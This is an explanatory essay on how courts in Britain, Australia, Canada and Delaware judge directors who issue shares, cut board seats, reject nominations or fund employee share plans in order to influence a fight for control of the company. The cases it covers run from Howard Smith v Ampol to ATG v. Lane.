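The directors replied that Millers needed capital. Their lawyers had advised them that they could properly issue the shares only for that reason, and the directors had matched the size of the issue to the amount required. Street, the trial judge, accepted that the need was real and urgent, but he found that it was not yet critical and that Millers normally met such needs by borrowing. Four directors testified that raising capital had been their only purpose, and he did not believe them. He found that their primary purpose had been to reduce Ampol's and Bulkships' share of the votes so that Howard Smith could go ahead with its bid. He also found that they had not acted for personal gain or to keep their seats.

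Lord Wilberforce, for the Privy Council, upheld the decision. He said that whether to raise money is a question of management, and that a court should not overrule the directors' decision if they made it honestly. But a judge deciding why they acted may consider how urgently the company needed the money. If the need was not urgent and the directors took an unusual or extreme step to meet it, the judge has reason to doubt that raising money was their only purpose.

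The court cancelled the share issue even though the directors had acted in good faith. Lord Wilberforce held that the company's constitution kept the shareholders' majority separate from the directors' powers, and that directors could not use their power to issue new shares to destroy one majority or create another.

*Howard Smith v Ampol* closely resembles Allen's example in *Blasius* of a board that dilutes a large shareholder so that a second buyer can pay everyone more. Howard Smith was offering the other shareholders 23 cents a share more than Ampol, but the Privy Council made no exception for the higher price. Unlike Allen's bidder, which was still frightening shareholders into giving it a majority, Ampol and Bulkships together already had one and were entitled to refuse to sell.

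### Teck v Millar

A Canadian judge had given directors more discretion two years earlier. Teck, a mining company, bought a majority of the voting shares in Afton Mines, a smaller company with an interest in a valuable copper deposit. Afton's directors preferred another mining company as a partner and signed a contract with it to develop the deposit. The contract would also give that company new Afton shares, and Teck sued to stop the directors.

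In *Teck Corporation Ltd v Millar* (1972), Berger, of the Supreme Court of British Columbia, allowed directors to consider who was trying to take control. He quoted an Australian judge who had thought it unrealistic to expect directors to take no interest in people they honestly believed would not serve the company well. Berger held that directors could resist a takeover, but only if they acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to believe that it would substantially harm the shareholders.

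The Privy Council cited this decision with approval, which is less surprising given what Berger found. *An attempt to rationalize Teck Corp’s departure from Hogg*, a commentary from the Canadian law school UBC Allard, points out that he found the directors' primary purpose was to get the best contract they could for Afton while they still had the power to make one. On that finding, they were not aiming at Teck's majority, although the contract threatened it. The commentary also argues that directors who act in good faith presumably have a proper purpose. The directors of Millers are a counterexample, because they acted honestly and still lost.

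The two judges' reasoning is harder to reconcile than their results. For Berger, a well-founded fear of what a bidder will do can justify resisting it. For Lord Wilberforce, the directors' fears no longer mattered once their main object was to break up a majority. Berger's approach is closer to *Unocal*, where thirteen years later the Delaware Supreme Court also required reasonable grounds for believing that a threat existed.

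### When directors have several purposes

Most boards act for more than one reason. In *Mills v Mills* (1938), the Australian judge Dixon remarked that a court could analyse a director's hopes and fears almost without end. He proposed to look for the substantial object that was the real ground of the board's action. If the directors would not have used the power except for an illegitimate object, he said, their action was void, even if it also did something useful for the company.

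Judges have drawn two tests from this passage. Under the primary purpose test, which Street and Lord Wilberforce applied to Millers, a court identifies the main purpose and asks whether it was proper. Under the "but for" test, it asks whether the board would have made the decision without the improper purpose. In *Whitehouse v Carlton Hotel* (1987), the articles gave one man all the directors' powers, and he issued shares to settle who would control the company after his death. Three judges of the High Court of Australia preferred the "but for" test. They thought it did not matter whether the improper purpose was dominant or only one of several significant causes.

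Lord Sumption agreed with them in *Eclairs*. He argued that a director with two reasons for the same decision has no need to rank them at the time, and that any ranking offered later in court will be artificial and defensive. His more basic argument was that the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to use their powers "only" for proper purposes, so any improper purpose, however minor, is a breach of duty. If courts still let some of these decisions stand, he thought, the only rational explanation is that the breach made no difference. He thought Lord Wilberforce had meant the same thing by "primary purpose", because the directors of Millers would not have issued shares when they did if they had not wanted to turn a majority into a minority.

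Of the other four justices, only Lord Hodge fully agreed with Lord Sumption. All five held that the JKX board had misused its power, but Lord Mance, Lord Neuberger and Lord Clarke declined to decide whether the "but for" test was correct, because nobody had argued the point at the hearing. Lord Clarke was inclined to agree with Lord Sumption. Lord Mance also saw the attraction of a single, simple test, but he was not sure that Lord Wilberforce had meant it. He expected the directors' discussions at the time to show their main purpose, but seldom what they would have done for other reasons. He also asked how certain a court would have to be that the board would have made the same decision without the improper purpose. *Directors' duties and the proper purpose rule* (2015), a commentary published a week later by the law firm Harneys, described the result as somewhat split and said it was unclear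 whether the law had changed.

The choice of test could have decided the case. Mann thought it "virtually inevitable" that the JKX board would have suspended the votes even if it had considered only the missing information. Under the "but for" test, that finding might have led him to uphold the suspension. But the company had never made this argument, and Mann raised the possibility only during closing speeches. He refused to let the company rely on it, because the investors had not had a proper chance to question the directors about it.

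#### One share issue under each test

Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each, and a challenger holds 55 of them. The company needs $110 for new machinery, so the board sells eleven new shares at $10 each to a friendly holder. The challenger's share of the votes falls to 49.5 per cent. The directors say they wanted both to buy the machinery and to defeat the challenger, and the judge believes them.

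In one version of the story, the directors cared more about the machinery than about defeating the challenger, but a bank had offered them a loan on good terms, and they would have accepted it if there had been no challenger. In the other, they cared more about defeating the challenger, but no bank would lend and nobody else would buy shares, so they would have sold the same eleven shares to the same person on the same day even without a challenger.

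| Test | Machinery mattered more, but they would otherwise have borrowed | Defeating the challenger mattered more, but they would have issued the shares anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Primary purpose, meaning the weightiest | Valid | Invalid |
| "But for" | Invalid | Valid |
| Invalid if it fails either test | Invalid | Invalid |
| Delaware's 2023 test | Probably invalid, because the loan would have met the need | Uncertain: the need was real, but the board must also show proper motives |

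Eclairs and Glengary had proposed the combined test at trial. It gives shareholders the most protection, but it cancels a share issue that the company needed and would have made anyway. Delaware's answer is uncertain in the second version because the UIP trial judge found some of that board's purposes "problematic" but still concluded that, on balance, the board was properly motivated. A court might not reach the same conclusion if defeating the challenger had been the main purpose.

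Bennett, an Australian barrister, illustrates the "but for" test with an analogy from school physics. If two light bulbs are wired in series, breaking one puts out the other, but if they are wired in parallel, the other stays lit. In the first version, the directors' reasons work like bulbs in series, because the directors would not have issued the shares without the wish to defeat the challenger. In the second, the reasons work like bulbs in parallel, because the need for machinery alone would have led the directors to issue the shares.

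The court has to ask whether the directors would have made the same decision without the improper purpose, including the same buyer, number of shares and date. If they would have sold the eleven shares to all the holders in proportion, the challenger could have bought six of them and kept a majority. The need for money would then explain why the company issued shares, but not why the challenger lost control.

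### Disguised motives and divided boards

Because purpose matters so much, directors have a strong incentive to hide theirs. Their lawyers can tell them which reasons a court will accept, and the board can then record those reasons in its minutes. As a result, an honest board that speaks carelessly may look worse in court than a dishonest one that takes legal advice.

The directors of Millers had taken advice, but they lost because their conduct did not fit their explanation. To hide its purpose, a board needs more than careful minutes. The company must really need the money, the board must have no obviously better way to raise it, and the terms and timing must make sense even without a fight for control. Few boards can arrange all this just as a challenger appears. A board that can may well deceive a judge about its motives, but the company will at least have had a good reason to issue the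 shares.

Gathering this evidence takes time. *Judgment reserved* (1972), a newspaper report in The Press from the end of the Millers trial, put the hearing at 29 days, with nine witnesses taking up 16 of them. In *Eclairs*, two of the three Court of Appeal judges thought a detailed inquiry into directors' minds was unsuited to a fast-moving fight for control, and upheld the suspension of votes partly for that reason. The UK Supreme Court reversed them. Lord Sumption pointed out that the High Court had protected both sides' positions on the day the investors sued, by letting the investors vote while their rights remained in dispute. Mann had then heard the case within seven weeks and decided it within three months.

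A board's purpose can be harder to identify because each director may have a different one. Mann examined the directors one by one and relied on the four out of seven who had wanted to stop the investors from voting. That works when most of the board shares a purpose. But suppose that a share issue passes by five votes to two, and that three of the five supporters want to raise money while the other two want to defeat a challenger and would otherwise have voted against it. Most of the supporters had a proper purpose, yet without the improper one the issue would have failed by four votes to three. It would therefore be valid if the court counted heads but invalid under the "but for" test. Lord Sumption acknowledged that a board's purposes are harder to rank when there are several directors, but under his own test a judge must still work out how each of them would have voted.

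Delaware's 2023 test reduces the need for such precision because the board bears the burden of proof. Seitz cites an article by Hamermesh and co-authors, who argue that *Unocal* lets courts strike down pretextual conduct even when nobody can clearly establish an improper purpose. If the board cannot explain why it needed to sell those shares to that buyer at that time, it loses, even if the judge never discovers the real reason.

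## Whether the justification and the response are good enough

A board can convince a judge that it gave its real reason and still lose, because Delaware's 2023 test also requires that the reason be a genuine threat and that the response not go too far.

### Which threats count

Courts let directors act when shareholders are about to vote without information they need, for instance because a challenger has hidden an agreement about what its candidates will do once elected. Directors may also act to prevent the permanent loss of a valuable opportunity, such as a takeover offer that will lapse if shareholders turn it down. In the UIP case, the company's main contracts were in danger.

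Courts do not accept the danger that shareholders will elect the wrong people as a justification. This rule is hard to apply because a board can nearly always describe its low opinion of a challenger as a threat to the company's strategy. It helps to ask whether the danger would remain if the shareholders knew everything the board knew and still wanted the challenger to win. A hidden agreement stops being a danger once shareholders know about it, but if well-informed shareholders want to sell the company's main asset, the board just disagrees with them.

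#### Mercier: an offer that might not come back

The directors in *Mercier v. Inter-Tel* (2007) thought shareholders were about to make a mistake, and they won in court. Inter-Tel, which made business telephone systems, had agreed to sell itself to Mitel for cash. A committee of independent directors supported the sale, but by the day of the vote it knew shareholders would reject it. The committee postponed the meeting and used the time to argue for the sale, which shareholders approved about a month later.

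Strine, who decided the case, declined to stop the sale. The directors reasonably feared that Mitel would withdraw if shareholders voted the sale down, and that Inter-Tel's share price would then fall sharply. Shareholders who later regretted rejecting the offer might have been unable to get it back, whereas shareholders who regret electing a director can replace him at a later meeting. The committee members were also not protecting their seats, since they were recommending a sale of the whole company.

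The delay left the vote intact because shareholders still decided whether to sell. The committee had only gained time to persuade them. Unlike the Shorewood and Atlas directors, it had not made it harder for the other side to win.

One objection is that directors who can postpone any vote they expect to lose can keep postponing until they win, while their opponents pay for a longer campaign. Strine's reasoning limits this by requiring that the delay be reasonably short and that the board fear losing something shareholders cannot recover. A board that put off an election merely because it was losing would struggle to meet the second condition.

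### Seats removed before an election

In *Pell v. Kill* (2016), the directors of Cogentix Medical, a medical-device company, planned to shrink its staggered board from eight seats to five, which would have cut the seats up for election from three to one. They claimed to be saving money. The Court of Chancery blocked the plan after finding that they had wanted to decide for themselves who would serve.

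Nine years later, David (2025) decided a very similar case, *Veton Vejseli v. Scott Duffy*, about the bitcoin-mining company Ionic Digital. Ionic had come out of the bankruptcy of Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender, and many of Celsius's creditors had received Ionic shares. Ionic restricted transfers of the shares and had not listed them on an exchange, so unhappy shareholders could not sell. They had only one of Allen's two protections against poor management, the vote, and Ionic had never held an election.

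Ionic had a staggered board of six seats, two of them vacant. On the evening of 6 February 2025, its chief legal officer sent the directors a document to sign that night. It set the date of the first annual meeting and cut the board to five seats, so that one seat would be up for election instead of two. Three of the four directors signed within hours, and Ionic announced the meeting without mentioning the cut. Two directors and a company lawyer then exchanged messages about how the challengers would react when they found out. The challengers nominated two candidates on 14 February, and Ionic disclosed the cut six days later.

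#### A clear day and a cloudy one

Ionic's directors argued that the business judgment rule should protect them because, in *Openwave v. Harbinger* (2007), it had protected another board that reduced its number of seats. But that board had acted nearly two months before a proxy contest began, and the court was satisfied that the board was not defending itself. Ionic's directors had known since August 2024 that a shareholder was gathering support to replace some of them. At a meeting in January 2025, they had discussed "hostile activists", and one director had suggested hiring a firm to solicit proxies. David therefore applied the stricter test.

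#### Why saving money and avoiding ties were not enough

The directors told the court that a smaller board would save money and that an odd number of seats would prevent tied votes. David accepted that either could be a good reason for shrinking a board, but she did not believe that either had motivated the directors. They had not met to discuss the change, and nothing written before they signed mentioned costs or ties. They had also given a different explanation at the start of the lawsuit, that the cut followed from ending a contract with Hut 8, the company that ran Ionic's mines. Hut 8's departure had reduced the board from eight seats to six, so it could not explain the drop to five.

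The seats themselves show how poorly the cut served its supposed purpose:

| | Six seats | Five seats |
|---|---|---|
| Seats up for election | 2 | 1 |
| Directors in office after the election | 5 | 4 |
| Most directors the challengers could have | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 |

If the board had kept six seats, filling the two up for election would have produced five voting directors, an odd number. Cutting the board to five seats would have left four directors, who could split evenly, until the company found a chief executive to fill the remaining vacancy. The seat the board removed was empty, so removing it saved only the fees of a future director. The board's other vacancy was in a class not up for election. Removing that seat instead would also have produced a five-seat board, and shareholders could still have filled two seats.

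One director, Scott Flanders, gave an explanation at trial that David found more believable. The board had doubted that it could recruit a good candidate in the middle of a fight, and wanted to wait until things were calmer. But waiting meant that the directors, not the shareholders, would choose who eventually joined them. David held, as the court had in *Pell*, that this was not a legitimate purpose.

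#### What preclusion and coercion mean in practice

David would have struck down the cut even if she had believed the directors. They had not considered other ways to save money, and the cut could not be necessary to prevent ties because it did nothing about them. It therefore lacked the required "closer fit" between means and end. A board cannot cite a good objective and then choose the method that happens to damage the challenger most.

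She also found the cut preclusive, although the challengers could still have won a seat. Following *Pell*, she looked at each seat the board had abolished, which the challengers could not win however many votes they collected. That weakens the argument Debevoise's lawyers expected, that a measure is acceptable if it only makes victory harder. The argument may still help a board that adds a hurdle, such as a longer notice period, but it probably won't help one that removes seats during a contest.

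A measure can leave every board seat open to challenge and still be coercive. Suppose a board signs a $100 million loan that falls due at once if shareholders elect a new majority, and the company could not repay it. Shareholders would be free to vote for the challenger, but many would vote for the existing directors to avoid bankruptcy, whatever they thought of either side. By contrast, a board that only warns shareholders about a real consequence is persuading them. Inter-Tel's directors feared that the share price would fall if the sale failed, but that fall would have come from losing Mitel's offer, not from a penalty the directors had arranged.

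### When a board may refuse a nomination

Ionic's directors won the other half of the same case. Ionic's advance notice bylaw required challengers to disclose their agreements about control of the company and the voting of its shares. Two businesses that owned no Ionic shares, Figure Markets and GXD Labs, financially backed the three shareholders behind the challenge. Figure Markets had proposed that Ionic list its shares on Figure's trading system, and GXD Labs wanted to replace Hut 8.

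The notice left out several agreements between the shareholders and these businesses. The challengers said the agreements had ended, one of them on the day they sent the notice. But that agreement contained a promise that continued after it ended. For a year, no member of the group could make a deal with Ionic about the group's aims unless Ionic agreed, among other things, to consider GXD for Hut 8's work, a listing on Figure's market, and Michael Abbate for chief executive. Abbate was Figure's chief investment officer and one of the two candidates.

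Shareholders deciding how to vote would have wanted to know this, so the board had identified a real threat to an informed vote. The challengers replied that the directors had already made up their minds. The directors had received a lawyer's memo listing the notice's faults at 5.53 p.m. and met to discuss it at 6 p.m. David thought this argument had some merit, particularly since the same directors had secretly removed a seat. But she believed their testimony that the outside businesses worried them, and the challengers could have complied simply by disclosing what the bylaw required. The board also hadn't delayed its response until it was too late to correct the notice, as nominations closed two days after the notice arrived.

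The challengers got a second chance anyway, because the injunction restoring the lost seat also reopened nominations.

#### Rules written during the fight

A board has more opportunity for abuse when it writes disclosure rules after a challenger appears. The directors of AIM ImmunoTech, a drug company, defeated an attempt to nominate candidates in 2022, then rewrote their advance notice bylaws while expecting another. In *Kellner v. AIM* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court held that one of the new bylaws was unintelligible and therefore invalid. It refused to enforce the other challenged bylaws because the board had adopted them for the improper purpose of obstructing the new contest. Some of the same requirements might have survived if the directors had adopted them when they weren't expecting a contest.

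Although the court rejected the board's rules, Kellner, the challenger, still did not get his candidates on the ballot. The court denied him further relief because he had given misleading answers about the arrangements behind his nomination.

### ATG v. Lane: well-founded suspicion and a missing rule

Secrecy did not defeat the challenger in a case the Court of Chancery decided on 28 August 2026. Empery Digital, a Nasdaq-listed company, had raised $500 million at $10 a share in July 2025 and adopted a strategy of buying and holding bitcoin. Ryan Lane, whose hedge fund led the investment, became chairman and joint chief executive. By the end of the year the shares had fallen to $4.57. On 8 January 2026 the company's market value was only 73 per cent of the value of its bitcoin.

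Will (2026) explains in *ATG Capital Opportunities Fund LP v. Ryan Lane* that this gap attracted investors. Someone who could buy shares at that discount and make Empery sell its bitcoin would receive about $100 for every $73 invested, a gain of 37 per cent before costs. ATG Capital, a fund run by Gabi Gliksberg, saw the opportunity, as did Tice Brown, who had taken part in the original $500 million investment.

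An acquaintance introduced the two men by email on 15 January. They spoke by telephone for more than an hour that afternoon, and ATG ordered more shares less than an hour after the first call. From 20 January they used Signal, a messaging service, with messages set to delete automatically. Brown met Lane on 28 January and demanded that Empery sell its bitcoin at once. He added, without being asked, that he was not working with ATG. Lane eventually had security escort him out.

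#### The poison pill and the transcript

On the same day, ATG disclosed that it held 10.4 per cent of Empery, nearly twice what it had reported two days earlier. The board responded on 2 February with a poison pill, a plan that penalises a shareholder who buys past a set level, here 12.5 per cent. According to the official minutes, the pill would protect shareholders while the company closed the gap between its share price and the value of its bitcoin.

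But according to an AI-generated transcript of the meeting, Lane told the directors that limiting ATG to 12.5 per cent would make it "not worth it" to put up candidates. A challenger pays for its whole campaign but receives any gain only in proportion to its stake, so limiting the stake limits what it can earn by winning. Lane added that the pill was "necessary in order for the board to remain in its position".

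This direct evidence of entrenchment did not decide the case. Empery ended the pill before the trial, on July 6 according to Empery Digital's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of that date. Will recorded what Lane had said but did not rule on whether the pill was lawful.

#### The refused nominations

On 26 February ATG nominated nine people to replace the whole board, and Brown nominated himself. The directors met a month later and rejected both nominations. Their letter to ATG was thirteen pages long. According to another AI-generated transcript, someone at the meeting said the letter threw in the kitchen sink. By the trial, the board relied on only two of its complaints, that ATG had hidden its relationship with Brown and that it had hidden a large bet against bitcoin.

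Will thought the directors had good reason to suspect coordination. She found that Gliksberg and Brown had probably discussed their plans for Empery, and she did not find it easy to believe Gliksberg's denial of a plan to sell the bitcoin. But Empery's bylaws did not require anyone nominating directors to disclose such a relationship. Shareholders proposing other business had to disclose all agreements and understandings, and the board could have written the nomination rule the same way.

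The directors relied instead on a requirement to name every "participant" in ATG's campaign. The bylaws used the federal definition, which covers candidates, people who ask for proxies and people who finance the campaign. Buying shares with the same aim as ATG did not make Brown a participant. He was not one of ATG's candidates, and there was no evidence that he had asked for proxies or financed the campaign.

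ATG's bet against bitcoin failed as a justification for similar reasons. ATG had shorted bitcoin funds, a trade that gains when bitcoin falls, in an amount equal to its holding in Empery. This let it profit if the gap closed, whether bitcoin rose or fell. The directors argued that other shareholders wanted bitcoin to rise and that ATG had a special incentive to sell quickly. Shareholders might well have found this important, but the bylaws required disclosure only of bets against Empery's own shares. Some companies with the same strategy have rules that cover bets on the assets they hold. Empery's directors also had not used their power to ask ATG for more information.

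#### Why refusal went too far

Will had already decided that the refusal broke the bylaws, but she still applied the 2023 test. The breaches alleged in the letter had not happened, so they could not be the threat. She did not treat the directors' mistake as proof that they were lying about their other concerns. She accepted that they had reasonable grounds to worry about ATG's plans for the bitcoin, and assumed, without deciding, that this worry amounted to a legitimate threat.

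CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery's Caution Against Reading Between the By-Lines*, a comment by a law firm, calls the board's concerns well-founded. That fairly describes the board's suspicions about ATG and Brown. But Will did not hold that a challenger's plan to liquidate a company is a threat a board may defend against. She insisted that directors may not block a contest because they consider the other side's plan destructive, which suggests that such an argument would be hard to win.

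The refusal failed because the board had an easier way to deal with the problem. It could have told shareholders about the telephone calls, the bet against bitcoin and the risks of selling, and asked them to vote against ATG. If it believed ATG's campaign material was misleading, it could have asked a court to order corrections. Removing ATG's candidates from the ballot meant the existing directors would run unopposed, so Will also found the refusal preclusive in practice. The directors had breached their duties, and ATG's nominations were valid.

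Will distinguished the trial court's decision in *Kellner*, where the challenger had concealed arrangements that a valid rule required him to disclose. ATG had not given the information either, but no rule the board relied on in its refusal letter required it. At trial, the board tried to justify the rejection with a broader reading of federal disclosure law. Will refused to consider that argument, because a board that rejects a nomination must tell the challenger why and cannot later defend the decision with a different rule.

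ATG's deleted messages might have proved what the board suspected. In her supplemental letter (2026), *ATG Capital Opportunities Fund LP v. Ryan Lane, et al*, Will ordered ATG to pay the legal costs caused by its failure to keep them. But she would not punish ATG by taking its candidates off the ballot, because the other shareholders would then have lost their choice of directors over something ATG had done.

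#### The meeting and the unfinished claims

Empery's annual meeting was due on 14 October. In a press release of 10 September, *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Empery Digital's Board Breached Its Fiduciary Duties* (2026), ATG Capital reported that it now held about 16 per cent of the shares, well above the pill's old limit. The fund also cut its slate from nine candidates to four, so it no longer sought to replace the whole board, although the judgment had left it free to do so.

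Vice Chancellor Will put off a decision on ATG's claims that the directors had also entrenched themselves by selling new shares and buying back old ones. The disputed sale appears to be the one announced on 23 March in Empery Digital's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), three days before the board refused the nominations. The company offered shares and warrants (rights to buy shares later) worth about $25 million.

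The buyback needs a different calculation because it reduces the number of votes. If the company buys m of its N shares from other people, a holder with v votes goes from v/N of the vote to v/(N − m). Basis Desk's *Empery Digital Repurchases 1.2M Shares in Buyback* (2026), an AI-generated news report based on company filings, says that Empery bought 1,196,193 shares in the week ending 20 November and then had 27,981,288 outstanding. A holder who had 16 per cent before the buyback and sold nothing would have risen to about 16.7 per cent. A buyback can therefore strengthen a challenger as easily as the directors, depending on who sells. To show that this one was a defence, ATG would need evidence of its purpose or its effect on particular holders.

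### What a board must prove

A board that interferes with a vote during a contest for control should be able to prove that:

- it had its stated reason in mind when it acted, ideally with a record made at the time;
- the danger was something more than shareholders choosing different directors or a different strategy;
- the measure would actually have reduced that danger;
- a milder step, such as campaigning, asking for information or a short delay, would not have been enough;
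- shareholders still had a realistic chance to elect the other side's candidates, to every seat that was open before the board acted;
- nobody faced a penalty, unrelated to the merits, for voting against the board.

If the board refused a nomination because information was missing, it must also point to a valid rule that clearly required that information, and it must have relied on that rule when it refused.

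## New shares for friendly holders and employees

When directors issue shares, they add voters who may decide the outcome, but they don't take a choice away from the existing voters as they do when they remove a board seat or refuse a nomination. The new voters may be a rival buyer, a friendly investor or the company's own employees, and courts have not treated all three the same way.

### Shares issued to stop a bidder

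The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Condec Corporation v. Lunkenheimer Company* (1967) concerned Condec's attempt to buy Lunkenheimer, a Cincinnati valve maker. Condec, which owned a competitor, held 21,000 of Lunkenheimer's roughly 414,000 shares when it made a public offer in April 1967 for another 190,000. By the close of business on 9 May, shareholders had agreed to sell it 191,017, which would give it a thin majority when added to the shares it already held.

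Lunkenheimer's managers preferred U.S. Industries, a larger company, and hurriedly negotiated a sale of the whole business to it over the weekend of 7 May. On 9 May Lunkenheimer also agreed to issue 75,000 new shares to a U.S. Industries subsidiary in exchange for the same number of U.S. Industries preference shares.

| Holder | Before the issue | After the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Condec, including the shares it had agreed to buy | 51.2% | 43.4% |
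| U.S. Industries | – | 15.3% |
| Other shareholders | 48.8% | 41.3% |

The companies said the new shares would keep Lunkenheimer in existence as a corporation after it sold its business, which they wanted for tax reasons and to avoid breaking Delaware's rules on dissolving a company. Marvel, the judge, replied that far fewer shares would have been enough for that. By the formula 2v − N, about 10,000 new shares would have cut Condec to half the votes, and the board issued more than seven times that many. The exchange brought in no money, and the companies had agreed to reverse it if the sale of the business fell through. Marvel found that the primary purpose of the exchange was to keep control from Condec and pass it to U.S. Industries, and he cancelled the shares.

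Marvel did this without finding that the directors had acted to save their jobs. But he also asked whether Condec endangered the company, much as a judge applying *Unocal* would later do. Lunkenheimer's managers complained about Condec's debts and low profits, but they had done little more than read some published reports and talk to one financial adviser. Marvel saw no evidence that Condec had ever substantially altered a business it joined.

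Twenty years later, in *Phillips v. Insituform of North America* (1987), a board admitted that it was issuing shares to impede a campaign for written consents, so the only question was whether its reason was good enough. Seitz recounts that Allen, who decided the case, accepted that directors may sometimes act against a shareholder who poses a special threat to the company. But he thought it extraordinary for the law to let a fiduciary act against someone whose interests he is supposed to serve. Allen stopped the Insituform board because it had little reason to expect any harm to the company.

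### Employees as friendly holders

A company has a much better explanation when it gives shares to its employees. In the United States, it usually does this through an employee stock ownership plan, a trust that holds the company's shares for its workers. The company often lends the trust money to buy new shares, then makes regular contributions that the trust uses to repay the loan. As the debt falls, the trustee moves shares into employees' individual accounts. The employees gradually become real owners, and the plan may improve their pay or morale.

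In *Shamrock Holdings, Inc. v. Polaroid Corp.* (1989), Berger, another Delaware judge, observed that employees who own shares are likely to care more about keeping their jobs than about a bidder's premium. A share plan therefore gives management "a leg up" in resisting a takeover.

Even so, employees can dislike their managers or want to sell. In *McPhail v. L. S. Starrett*, which involved shares reserved for employees during a takeover fight, a federal appeals court refused to assume without evidence that fear of dismissal would make employees vote as management directed. Courts have worried more about whether the board would cast employees' votes for them than about whether employees would probably agree with the board.

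#### Norlin: employees who had no vote

Norlin made musical instruments and printed financial documents. On two days in January 1984, Piezo Electric Products and the investment bank Rooney, Pace bought about 32 per cent of its common stock. Norlin asked a federal court to stop them from buying more, and lost on 20 January. Over the next five days, its board handed out just over a million votes:

| Date | Recipient | Votes | Payment |
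|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Andean, a wholly owned subsidiary | 28,395 | Cancellation of a $965,454 debt that Norlin owed it |
| 25 January | Andean | 800,000 | A promissory note for $20 million |
| 25 January | A new employee share plan | 185,000 | A promissory note for $6.8 million |

The directors kept the right to vote all these shares, which brought their total to 49 per cent of the votes. Even if everyone voted, a challenger would have needed about 98 per cent of the remaining votes to beat them.

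In *Norlin Corporation v. Rooney, Pace Inc* (1984), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, upheld an order barring Norlin from voting the shares. The subsidiary's shares were the easier problem, because New York and Panama, where Norlin was incorporated, both had laws against a subsidiary voting its parent's shares. Norlin argued that Panama's law governed and contained an exception that covered it. The court thought it would be absurd for Norlin to escape a rule that both places had adopted.

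No statute settled who could vote the employees' shares, so the court examined when the board had created the plan, what it cost the company, who the trustees were and who controlled the votes. The board had set up the plan on the same day it issued the shares, five days after losing in court. The company received no real payment. All three trustees were directors, and the directors controlled the votes. When the board wrote to shareholders to explain the share issues, the only reason it gave was its opposition to the bidders. The court concluded that the plan's only purpose was to keep the directors in power.

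The directors also argued that they needed time to study alternatives with their bankers. The court answered that a board should study a threat before responding to it, and refused to let the directors lock up the votes while they decided. In a memorandum written about two weeks later, *Business Judgment Rule/Norlin Corp. v. Rooney, Pace Inc*, Summergrad (1984) drew attention to the burden of proof. Once a challenger showed that directors had acted to maintain control, the directors lost the usual presumption in their favour and had to prove that their defence was fair and reasonable.

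An executive who is also trustee of the company's employee share plan has a conflict of interest in a takeover bid, even if the plan is much older than the bid. The Southern District of New York's *Danaher Corp. v. Chicago Pneumatic Tool Co.* (1986) describes a company president, Latimer, who held both roles. He told shareholders to reject Danaher's bid and said he did not plan to sell Danaher the employees' shares. He would probably have lost his job if Danaher had won, which made it hard for him to decide impartially what was best for the employees.

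#### Polaroid: employees who paid and could choose

In June 1988 Shamrock Holdings, which Roy Disney and his family controlled, told the camera maker Polaroid that it owned nearly 5 per cent of the company and wanted a friendly meeting. The two sides set the meeting for 13 July. On 12 July Polaroid's board adopted an employee plan holding about 14 per cent of the shares, and the meeting never took place.

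The Eleventh Circuit's *Herman v. NationsBank Trust Company* (1997), a later case about the plan's trustee, puts the employees' stake at 13.4 per cent. Issuing those shares would have reduced Shamrock's own holding only from just under 5 per cent to a little over 4, but a Delaware takeover law gave them a larger effect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Shamrock Gives Up 8-Month Battle for Polaroid After Del. Court Acts*, a hostile bidder had to acquire 85 per cent of a company's shares to merge with it. If the employees refused to sell, Shamrock would therefore fall short once holders of another 1.6 per cent also refused.

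Polaroid's chief executive, MacAllister Booth, denied that this was the plan's purpose. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported his testimony that the plan arose from a need to compensate employees and improve morale. Shamrock replied that Polaroid's own documents showed a rush to finish before a "raider surfaces", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Polaroid’s Rush on ESOP Illegal, Shamrock Claims*. Polaroid said it had started work on the plan before Shamrock appeared. Both accounts could be true, because analysts and managers had known for years that Polaroid was vulnerable to a takeover, and a plan older than Shamrock's approach might still have been a defence against any bidder.

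Berger upheld the plan after a trial in *Shamrock Holdings, Inc. v. Polaroid Corporation*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided on 6 January 1989. She found that the board had adopted and enlarged it partly as a defence, but that it was fundamentally fair.

Polaroid's employees had paid for their shares through a 5 per cent pay cut and reduced benefits. The trust bought 9.7 million shares with $15 million in cash and a $285 million loan, both from Polaroid. The other shareholders gave up part of their ownership, but their company now had a smaller wage bill. At Norlin, only the directors had gained or given up much.

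The Polaroid employees also voted the shares in their own accounts and told the trustee, eventually an outside bank, whether to sell them to a bidder. The trustee then had to offer the unallocated shares for sale in the same proportions. The Eleventh Circuit noted that Berger had upheld the plan largely because the employees were in control.

Employees had less control than this suggests. Only the shares bought with the $15 million, about a twentieth of the total, went immediately into individual accounts, so a few employees' instructions could determine what happened to millions of shares not yet allocated to anyone. The plan also treated silence as a decision not to sell, which helped management. In March 1989, when Polaroid and Shamrock were both offering to buy shares, the trustee held back 4.3 million of the plan's shares, although employees had expressly told it to keep only 53,387.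 It kept most of the rest under the rule for unallocated shares. The US Secretary of Labor objected, arguing that the trustee was responsible for deciding what to do with unallocated shares and those whose owners had not replied.

In January, Berger had found no evidence that Shamrock could not win over the employees. By March, more than two-thirds of them had signed a petition against its bid. When the Delaware Supreme Court sent the case back for her to consider alongside Polaroid's newer defences, she noted the petition but did not change her mind about the plan. The employees were free to support Shamrock, and their preference for Polaroid did not make the plan unlawful.

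#### A friendly investor at Polaroid

One of those newer defences was a share issue to a friendly investor. In January 1989 the board agreed to sell $300 million of voting preferred stock to Corporate Partners, an investment fund whose brochure offered companies "a large, supportive shareholder". The money would help pay for a $1.1 billion buyback. Advisers had told the directors that they could not issue voting shares to an ally to improve their position in an election, but could issue them to an independent investor for a proper business purpose.

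The fund's marketing makes this distinction look rather weak. But Corporate Partners had not promised to vote for management, except that it would have to cast any votes above 20 per cent of the total as the board directed or in proportion to everyone else's votes. It was also free to sell its shares to Shamrock. Polaroid had been negotiating with the fund for months before Shamrock announced a proxy contest.

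On the worst assumptions for Shamrock, the employees, Corporate Partners and management would together have 33.4 per cent of the votes after the buyback, Shamrock would have 9.6 per cent, and 57 per cent would be uncommitted. Shamrock would need about 71 per cent of the uncommitted votes to win, while management would need 29 per cent. Berger accepted that this was a difficult task but concluded that Shamrock could still win, because arbitrageurs and other short-term investors held at least 22 per cent of the existing shares and might well support a sale.

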